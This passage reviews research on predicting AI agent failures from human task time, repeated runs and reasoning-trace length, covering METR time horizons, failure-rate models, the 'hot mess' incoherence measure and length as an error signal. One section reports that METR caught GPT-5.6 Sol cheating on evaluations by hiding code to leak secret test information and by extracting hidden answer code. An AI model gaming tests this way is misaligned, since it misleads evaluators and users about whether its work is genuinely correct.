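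This means that an agent is hardly more likely to fail at a 25-minute task than at a three-minute one, at least among tasks like METR's. It also means that a model needs a much smaller improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch, the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

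Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used the relationship in the other direction, to estimate human time from model results. They assumed that a model's chance of solving a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They estimated all three quantities from the models' results alone. On METR's original 170 tasks, the difficulty scores explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in time. Liu and colleagues then applied this conversion to benchmarks without exact human times, covering software repairs, machine learning competitions, office work and computer security. They report that the predicted times agree well with the human annotations that do exist.

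The 81% is high partly because the tasks range so widely in length, from a few seconds to many hours. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that human time would explain much less among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes.

BRIDGE also can't detect when a task is easy for people but hard for models, which is the mismatch that matters most here. If a task takes a person two minutes but defeats most models, BRIDGE will assign it a long human time, and only timing people on the task would reveal the error. In the computer security benchmark, Liu and colleagues left out every task that no model had solved, because the difficulty of such tasks can't be estimated reliably. A mismatch would be easiest to find among those tasks.

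### Quick for people, hard for agents

Human completion time predicts agent success less well in other kinds of work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 tasks that require operating a computer as an office worker would. In one, the agent files an expense claim in an old web portal. It must follow a tutorial, read amounts off messy receipts, trace an order through email and bank records, react to a message that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

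The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Yet *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% time horizon of the older Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A time horizon for software work evidently doesn't carry over to office work. Strict scoring explains some of the gap, since Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit.

In *OSWORLD 2.0*, 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for humans were hard for agents, compared with 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for humans. Human difficulty therefore has some predictive value, but someone who delegated only the human-easy tasks would still give the agent a hard one nearly half the time. Agents typically failed because they forgot stated constraints, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking, or didn't verify their work, rather than because they had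 trouble operating the software. People who do office work every day may avoid these mistakes almost without noticing, which could be why such tasks seem easy to them.

Nguyen and Fithian cite two more findings of a low correlation between human time and AI success, one by METR itself on questions about videos and one by another group on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Even within AI research, the kind of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's November update *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for the company's own coding agents. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, a difference of 11 points. By kind of work, the rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users, a difference of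 54 points. These kinds of work may also differ in length, which would explain part of the 54-point difference.

OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time even on tasks in the two-to-four-hour band. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from company data like these that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can do. He is a commentator with a firm thesis, and companies don't choose or score their tasks as METR does, but it is plausible that the horizons overstate this length to some degree. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), points to conditions of METR's tasks that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people.

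The people who set METR's times know the field but not the particular project. Someone who works on a program every day may take ten minutes to fix a bug that would take a newcomer two hours. If they use their own ten minutes to read the agent's chances off the curve, they will overestimate them.

### Half-lives and changing risk

In 2025, as Zhao recounts, the philosopher Toby Ord observed that METR's data fit a constant risk of failure for every minute that a task would take a person, much like the constant risk per step in mechanical work. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

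S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If the risk of failure is constant, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 27 minutes. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Human time | METR's curve, b = 0.58 | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.8% |
| 5 minutes | 91% | 98.8% |
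| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

The curves agree at one point but differ greatly elsewhere. On five-minute tasks, the failure rate is about one in 12 under one curve and one in 80 under the other.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". A hazard rate is the risk of failing in the next moment for a run that has not failed yet. He was responding to others who had fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. One analysis found k values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. If Ord were right, a user should supervise the start of a task most closely, because an agent that gets through the first hour would be less likely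 to fail in the second.

In November 2026, Zhao showed that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose, for example, that at every task length, an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its risk of failure never changes within a task.

| Human time | Success, 8-hour half-life | Success, 30-minute half-life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95.8% | 50% | 72.9% |
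| 1 hour | 91.7% | 25% | 58.3% |
| 4 hours | 70.7% | 0.4% | 35.6% |
| 4.5 hours | 67.7% | 0.2% | 34.0% |

Across all tasks, 27% of runs would fail in the first half hour, but only 4.5% of the remaining runs would fail in the half hour after the fourth hour. The rate falls because the agent has failed nearly all the tasks of the second kind by then, so the remaining runs are almost all on tasks that suit it. A researcher who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail a task the longer it works on it.

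Zhao proves that whenever b is 1 or less, a suitable mixture of constant-risk tasks would produce exactly METR's curve. More generally, the curve is compatible with every within-task k that is at least as large as b. For Opus 4.5, with b ≈ 0.58, the risk could fall, stay constant or rise, and more data of the same kind would not show which. For any published pair of horizons, b is 1 or less if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. If it is more than a quarter, only a rising risk fits within Zhao's model. Ord had himself mentioned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that averaging over tasks could make the risk appear to fall.

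### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for an agent. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on a task, as predicted by the curve, four independent attempts would all have the same outcome only 12.5% of the time. On tasks far from the agent's horizon, the attempts would usually agree anyway. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, with independent runs and the fitted success rates, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data should be unanimous, but 83% were.

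An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours will therefore solve many four-hour tasks nearly every time and fail many others nearly every time, rather than having an even chance on each. Human completion time doesn't show which tasks it will fail. For a weekly job, a carefully checked trial run is probably more informative than an estimate of how long a person would need.

Some tasks do have mixed outcomes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. A user who saw the model succeed once on one of the other ten could easily expect too much of the next run.

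Zhao uses pairs of runs to learn about the risk within a task. If the risk is constant, the chance that two runs both survive a 30-minute task equals the chance that one run survives an hour of the same work. In the invented example, both runs succeed on 91.7% of the 30-minute tasks of the first kind and 25% of those of the second, an average of 58.3%. This is exactly the single-run average at one hour. The general rule is

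chance that both runs succeed at t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

The gap between the pair curve and the single-run curve is smaller than this doubling of time if the risk rises within a task, and larger if the risk falls.

In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose 95% confidence interval indicated a falling risk. In the older release, the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to remove any similarity due to launching them together. The newer release is less clear, because three of the five leading models with suitable data gave the same result, but none of the ten did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

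These results also depend on assumptions that the data can't test, including that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. If it doesn't, the results may only reflect that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than its human completion time. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants carried out much of the derivation, although Zhao reports checking the proofs. The result about the curve rests on well-known mathematics and is easy to verify with examples like the one above. The evidence for a rising risk is much more tentative. A better experiment would stop the same tasks at several points and run each version repeatedly.

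Zhao also cites a calculation of how much the time horizon shrinks when an agent must succeed repeatedly. The task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% time horizon. It would be four times shorter if the risk in each task were constant. Agreement between runs therefore reduces the effect of requiring consistency, though only on tasks the agent can already do.

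### Agents at the edge of the suite

To estimate an agent's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent solves and longer ones that it fails, but the best agents now fail too few. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its January task suite. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the last point on the page's plot is Claude Mythos, from May 2026.

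The next problem was cheating, which for METR (2026) includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

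The resulting time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and scores runs in which a model cheats. Suppose a model honestly solves five of ten long tasks, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 71% if METR drops those runs. Cheating is among the hardest failures for a user to notice, because the work passes its tests.

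In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a constrained competition to speed up the training of a small language model. In November, METR released a broader update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

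In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Rating an argument presumably takes a person far less time than many programming tasks that the same models complete. If so, a user who relied only on human completion time would trust the models' ratings more than their programs.

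## Whether longer reasoning makes failures less repeatable

Checking a model's answers in a trial run is useful only if the next run turns out the same way. Suppose two hypothetical models each average 70% on the same ten questions, but one always fails the same three while the other has a 30% chance of failing each question. After a few runs, a user of the first model knows which three questions to handle some other way, but a user of the second can't learn which answers will be wrong next time, however often they repeat the test.

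In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, measured which of these two patterns reasoning models' errors resemble and whether the pattern changes as traces get longer. They mainly wanted to know whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving haphazardly, but their measurements also show how far a user can learn a model's weak spots.

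### Bias, variance and incoherence

The method splits a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much individual runs scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

incoherence = total variance / total error

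If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, a model that passes a question with probability p has an error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p) on that question. The table gives the totals for the two invented models over ten questions.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

With pass/fail scoring, incoherence is also the chance that a failed run would succeed if repeated, which is zero for the steady model and 70% for the erratic one. Incoherence doesn't measure how often a model fails, so even a model that fails each question only 1% of the time has an incoherence of 0.99.

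### Thirty runs per question

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about an AI's own preferences, such as whether it would accept being disconnected.

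Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers ran each question three times with each of ten random sets of example questions in the prompt. The measured variance therefore includes the effect of changing the examples, and a user who repeats exactly the same prompt would probably see somewhat less variance.

They then grouped the questions by average trace length, or by number of actions for the software problems, and calculated incoherence for each group. Incoherence rose with length for all the models, on both multiple-choice questions and software problems. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones were more accurate. The researchers asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models for a probability for each option, so an unsure model could have given the same cautious estimate every time,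 but the estimates varied between runs.

The effect of model size on repeatability varied across questions. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the questions with the shortest traces, errors became more repeatable as models got larger. On those with the longest traces, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly in the group with the longest traces, so it made up more of the remaining error.

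"Easy" and "hard" here refer to how long the model reasoned, not to how hard people find the question. Average trace lengths were about the same in the three hardest of GPQA's human-labeled difficulty categories. The calculation assumes that every official answer is right. If one is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer is scored as making the same error every time. As models improve on easy questions, such cases make up a growing share of the remaining errors, which could explain part of the fall in incoherence on those questions.

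### Traces that happen to be long and traces made longer

Difficulty could explain both the longer traces and the higher incoherence. To hold difficulty fixed, Hägele and colleagues split the responses to each question at that question's median length. The longer half had much higher incoherence, while accuracy was similar in both halves. They found the same when they split runs on software tasks by number of actions.

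Accuracy can stay the same while repeatability changes. Suppose a model's short responses are always right on one question and always wrong on another, while its long responses are right half the time on both. Accuracy across the two questions is 50% either way, but incoherence is 0 for the short responses and 0.5 for the long ones.

Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in incoherence between naturally short and naturally long responses. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct mistakes, but they couldn't confirm this. In Qwen3's traces, the frequency of the word "wait" had no clear relationship with incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU incoherence was higher when the word appeared more often.

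A user who selects a higher effort setting therefore has little reason to expect failures to be less repeatable. An unusually long trace at a fixed setting is more likely to mean that the model has no stable answer to that question. The instability may cause the length rather than result from it, much as a wrong turn can make a trace longer.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the split at the median. On many questions, short plausible arguments can support fewer of the answer options than long ones can. Long responses would then vary more in their answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The experiment can't rule this out. This possibility makes little difference to a user, since errors in long responses would be less repeatable either way, but it weakens the claim that reasoning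 for longer makes a model erratic.

### Disputes over the measure

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), another LessWrong post, mainly disputes the paper's claim about model size. RobertM argues that the abstract emphasised cases in which incoherence rose with size, although in most experiments it stayed the same or fell. In the comments, the paper's co-author Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rose with size in two of three settings.

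Those two settings provide little evidence about repeated runs. One is a survey in which eleven people ranked animals, AI models, famous humans and organisations by intelligence or coherence. In the other, small models learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. They always chose their most probable next token, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeating the same problem. In a blog post revised after the criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model size inconsistent and describe the link with long tasks, which RobertM had not disputed, as their most robust finding.

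RobertM also objected to the word "incoherence", because a model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. One of the authors accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

Incoherence can fall even as a model makes more mistakes. With pass/fail scoring, if a model's success rate falls from 70% to 40% on every question, its incoherence also falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The rise in incoherence with length therefore has to come from how the errors are spread over runs and questions. A commenter on the post called the link trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance, but more mistakes alone don't explain the rise.

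The choice of error measure matters more. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. They also report the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The table shows both, along with pass/fail scoring, for an invented model that names one of four options in each run. The KL figures include the 10⁻¹² that the researchers add to each option's probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

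| Answers over many runs | Pass/fail | Brier | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four options equally often | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

For single-letter answers, the KL version thus counts almost any variation as near-total incoherence, so a KL value of 0.93 doesn't mean that 93% of failed runs would succeed on a second try. The rise in incoherence with length is more reliable than the absolute values, because Hägele and colleagues also found it under the Brier score, and the software results use pass/fail scoring of individual tests.

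### How often agents repeat their results

In METR's data, repeated runs agreed with each other more often than independent runs at the fitted success rates would, so agents are steadier than the erratic model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show how far agents are from the steady model. They ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the expected results of five runs for two of these agents, one using DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding) and the other using Mistral's larger Devstral-2.

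| Model | Success in a single run | All five fail | Mixed results | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 47.1% | 37.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem, all five runs would fail on about 12% of problems and all five would succeed on 0.5%. If its result on a given problem never changed between runs, there would be no mixed results. The agent consistently fails some problems and consistently solves others, but its results are mixed on more than a third of the set.

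The runs differed even at temperature zero, which removes random sampling. Small rounding differences in the hardware and software can change a token. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then produced different solutions. In a long task, such a difference has more steps in which to grow, which may be one reason long runs end differently.

An overall score can hide this instability. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on 32 combinations of coding scenario and simulated user. The quality score was stable, averaging 67 with a standard deviation of 0.94 points. But 16 combinations passed in some runs and failed in others, while 15 passed every time and one failed every time. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose such variation, so a stronger model would probably show less of it.

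Newer models still have this problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. It measured outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², which gives 1 for the steady model and 0.16 for the erratic one. Consistency was low across all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. This may be partly because a model that always fails a task counts as fully consistent on it.

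In GAIA, a set of research and computer tasks that people can usually complete, harder levels need more steps. As the level rose, outcomes became more consistent for some models and less consistent for others. This doesn't contradict the results on incoherence, because incoherence describes only the errors, while outcome consistency also counts successes.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, found similar instability on 108 long professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between bands (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

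### What a user gains from asking twice

If a question has only one right answer, at least one of two different answers must be wrong, but two matching answers could both be wrong. The table shows what happens when a user asks the two invented models every question twice, in separate conversations.

| Result | Steady model | Erratic model, wrong answers always match | Erratic model, wrong answers never match |
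|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 70% | 49% | 49% |
| Answers differ | 0% | 42% | 51% |
| Same wrong answer twice | 30% | 9% | 0% |
| Share of matching answers that are right | 70% | 84% | 100% |

A second answer from the steady model adds nothing, but one from the erratic model exposes at least 70% of its wrong first answers. That 70% is the erratic model's incoherence under pass/fail scoring, so incoherence also measures how useful a second try is for detecting errors. The second answer will also contradict 30% of the right first answers, causing false alarms.

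When two answers disagree, a third can break the tie. If a question has two possible answers, a majority vote of three raises accuracy to 78% when the model is right 70% of the time, but lowers it to 22% when the model is right 30% of the time. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, but bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore makes the remaining errors more repeatable, and extra runs will not reveal them.

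Repeated tries help agents most when something can check their work. With five tries, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the software problems at least once, up from 34.4% with one. A user with good tests can keep the version that passes. Without tests, the results are hard to compare because two correct repairs may look quite different. An agent that sends emails or deletes files may not get a second try.

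How much it helps to ask an easy question again depends on the kind of failure. A random slip will probably not recur. A model that reads an altered puzzle as the famous original may well make the same mistake each time, and GPT-4 failed the Alice problem almost every time with certain numbers. The MMLU results suggest that larger models' errors are more repeatable on questions they reason about only briefly, so a second try may expose fewer of those errors. When both answers match on a question that looks easy, a user sees even less reason to check.

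## Reasoning length as a signal of difficulty and error

The length of a reasoning trace is available with the first answer, whereas asking twice requires another run. If models reason longer on problems that take people longer, a long trace suggests that people would find the problem hard. If wrong answers come with longer traces than right ones, a long trace also suggests that the answer may be wrong. These claims are separate because a model can use the most tokens on the problems that take people longest and still make its mistakes on other problems.

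### Human response times and token counts

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared people's response times with the number of tokens in reasoning models' traces on the same problems. The problems were of seven kinds, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC's grid puzzles took the most of both.

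Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between human time and DeepSeek-R1's trace length averages 0.57 among problems of the same kind and is 0.97 across the seven kinds. The 0.97 is less useful because it compares only seven averages, and it is already obvious that a grid puzzle takes more thought than a sum. The 0.57 matters more for comparing similar problems. It means that human time accounts for about a third of the variation in trace length, and it is close to the 0.59 correlation between token count and cohort error rate on the Korean exam.

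Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that the match between trace length and human difficulty reflects similar reasoning. When they varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces or removed them, accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers. They suspect that models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and now reproduce that pattern.

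A copied pattern could still be useful to a user, but it might fail on unfamiliar problems. Hu and Wang cite evidence that copying is not the main cause of the match between reasoning length and the time people take. When developers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's traces, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If copying long solutions produced the match, the smaller models should have kept more of it.

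Hu and Wang also compared easier and harder sums, for example with and without carrying, or with two numbers and with three. The harder sums took more tokens on average in 47 of 48 comparisons across two models and three effort settings. Vankov and colleagues used only 12 problems to compare one- and two-digit numbers, so they may have missed a small difference.

### Whether the effort setting changes the match

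Hu and Wang mainly asked whether the match with human times depends on the effort setting. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven kinds of problem. The correlation across kinds was 0.89 at every setting, and the correlations within each kind barely changed. They conclude that training determines how a model divides its effort among problems, and that the setting only limits how much effort it can use.

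The experiment doesn't fully support this. The setting changed trace length only modestly, and hardly at all on arithmetic. Hu and Wang note that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting didn't change trace length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, because the data were only about 2.4 times as probable if the setting made no difference as if it did.

They left out the grid puzzles, where reasoning effort clearly matters. In LeGris and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on such puzzles nearly tripled between low and high effort. The effort setting probably has little effect on problems the model would finish quickly anyway. On harder ones, a user who wants to compare trace lengths should keep the setting fixed.

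### Close calls in content moderation

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) uses a task without right answers. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post from each pair that was more likely to violate a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson designed some choices to be harder than others. If only one post contains a racist slur, the choice is easy, but if both contain the same slur, or neither contains any, the judge has to weigh details such as the topic and the replies.

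People took 31% longer on these close calls, and the models used from 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) more tokens. The correlation between human time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs.

Most of this gap comes from noise in the human times, which also depend on each person's reading speed and attention. Davidson estimated that even a predictor based on every feature varied in the posts would reach a correlation of only about 0.26 with individual times. Averaging alone didn't produce the high values, since random groups of the same size left the correlation near 0.15 to 0.19. Trace length therefore predicts which kinds of decision take people longer much better than it predicts how long a particular person will take over a particular pair.

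The models agreed with the human choice on 75% to 95% of the pairs they reasoned about least and on 51% to 63% of those they reasoned about most. Guessing would give 50%. A platform could reasonably send the pairs with long reasoning traces to human reviewers. But the disagreements aren't necessarily model errors, because only one person judged each pair and another might have sided with the model.

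### How well length separates right from wrong

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested models on 820 new problems that combine several kinds of reasoning about mostly familiar facts. The average token count rose steadily and roughly exponentially with a problem's difficulty. The difficulty scale comes from the models' own scores, so the result links length to what is hard for models, which may not be hard for people. The token counts also include the question and are averaged over many models, so they can't show how reliable a signal the length of a single trace is.

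Researchers usually measure that reliability with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures how well answer length separates wrong answers from correct ones. It reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for eight models on MATH-500, and up to 0.965 on another set of competition problems. An AUROC of 0.87 means that the wrong answer is longer in 87 of 100 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The researchers had predicted that length would be more informative in reasoning models, but the averages were 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Gemma 3 27B, which has no reasoning training, had the highest value.

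The signal depends on the kind of question. When the researchers tested it on a benchmark they had not fitted it to, the AUROC fell for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. The largest of those drops would take an AUROC of 0.87 down to 0.65. A user who has learned what counts as a long trace for algebra can't assume that the same length suggests an error on a question about a contract.

Even within one benchmark, the length of a single trace may be a weak sign of whether its answer is right. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one across four benchmarks, but the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped substantially. For agents that search for information, *How AI agents search* found that right answers mostly came with shorter traces, but the effect was generally small and absent in some agents.

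On some tasks, longer traces instead accompany better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scored models on the causal links they extracted from documents. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. The correlations were weak for every model, but a user who chose to check the answers with long traces would have been checking slightly better ones. This may be because finding every link in a document takes more reasoning, so a short trace can mean that the model missed some.

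The obvious alternative to length is stated confidence, the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. Stated confidence is already on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas length needs a new baseline for each model, setting and type of question. But stated confidence isn't stable either, since the probabilities that models gave in Hägele and colleagues' experiments varied from run to run. Length's AUROC of 0.87 makes it the better signal only if stated confidence does worse on the same questions.

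People who run a model themselves can also use the probabilities it assigned to each token, which chat users normally don't see. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked how the uncertainty in these probabilities rises and falls along a trace and found that the pattern strongly predicted whether answers in mathematics and logic were right.

### Why similar effort doesn't mean similar errors

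On de Varda and colleagues' arithmetic problems, models used more tokens on the sums that took people longer, but they made almost no errors, which leaves too few to compare with human errors. According to Davidson, the human times were averages over people who had solved the problem, so they don't reflect how often people failed.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from three of the tasks to compare right and wrong attempts. Wang subtracted the average log duration of right attempts from that of wrong attempts and divided the result by the standard deviation, so a positive value means that wrong attempts were longer. The AUROCs in the table are converted from these values, assuming that log durations are normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong attempts. The grid-puzzle row includes only the four models with the most data.

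| Task | Models: difference | Models: approximate AUROC | People: difference | People: approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | 1.47 to 3.13 | 0.85 to 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 0.59 to 1.42 | 0.66 to 0.84 | +0.07 | 0.52 |
| Relations between items | 0.82 to 1.96 | 0.72 to 0.92 | −0.31 | 0.41 |

On the grid puzzles, people and models tended to spend longer on the same items, although the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. But among attempts at the same puzzle, a long one is a warning sign only for models. Models that failed a puzzle wrote longer traces than models that solved it, whereas people who solved a puzzle took roughly 27% longer than people who failed it. Some of the people who failed seem to have given up early, since the fastest quarter of human failures involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter.

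Wang had only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so this result compares different models and might not hold for repeated attempts by a single model. The relations task is a partial exception, because correct answers had longer traces when Wang analysed the models separately and held the item fixed. But each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so the finding is fragile.

### Short errors on easy questions

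Reasoning length can be a good signal of error overall and still miss the errors that would surprise a user. In an invented example, a model answers 800 questions that people find easy and 200 that they find hard, and the user calls a trace long if it exceeds a fixed number of tokens.

| Questions | Right, short | Right, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 760 | 16 | 22 | 2 |
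| Hard | 80 | 60 | 6 | 54 |

If the user checks the 132 answers with long traces, they find 56 of the 84 errors. This is efficient because 42% of those answers are wrong, compared with only 3% of the answers with short traces. The user catches 54 of the 60 errors on hard questions but only 2 of the 24 on easy ones, so most of the remaining errors are on questions that looked easy.

The AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.79 for the whole set, 0.74 among the hard questions and 0.53 among the easy ones. The overall figure is higher than both of the others because length also separates hard questions from easy ones, which the user could have done unaided. Checking every hard question would take 200 checks and find 60 errors. Using length saves the user 68 checks but finds only two errors that they would have missed by relying on their own sense of difficulty. An AUROC from a mixed set of questions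 can therefore overstate how much length adds to human judgement.

How closely a real model resembles this one depends on why it fails on easy questions. Harmful overthinking produces long traces, so length would flag it, but a misreading may not produce a long trace. One GIM problem presents a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in the letterhead and asks which building hosted the meeting the letter describes. ZIP codes were introduced in 1963, so the meeting probably never took place. A model that misses the anachronism has little left to work out, so it would probably answer quickly and report high confidence if asked.

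### What users see when the trace is hidden

When a company hides the trace, developers can often still get its length. IntuitionLabs reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all charge for reasoning tokens at the same rate as for visible text. Davidson collected token counts for o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although only Gemini provided summaries of its reasoning at the time. The counts can be coarse. OpenAI reported o3's counts in blocks of 64 tokens, about a fifth of the model's average trace in Davidson's study.

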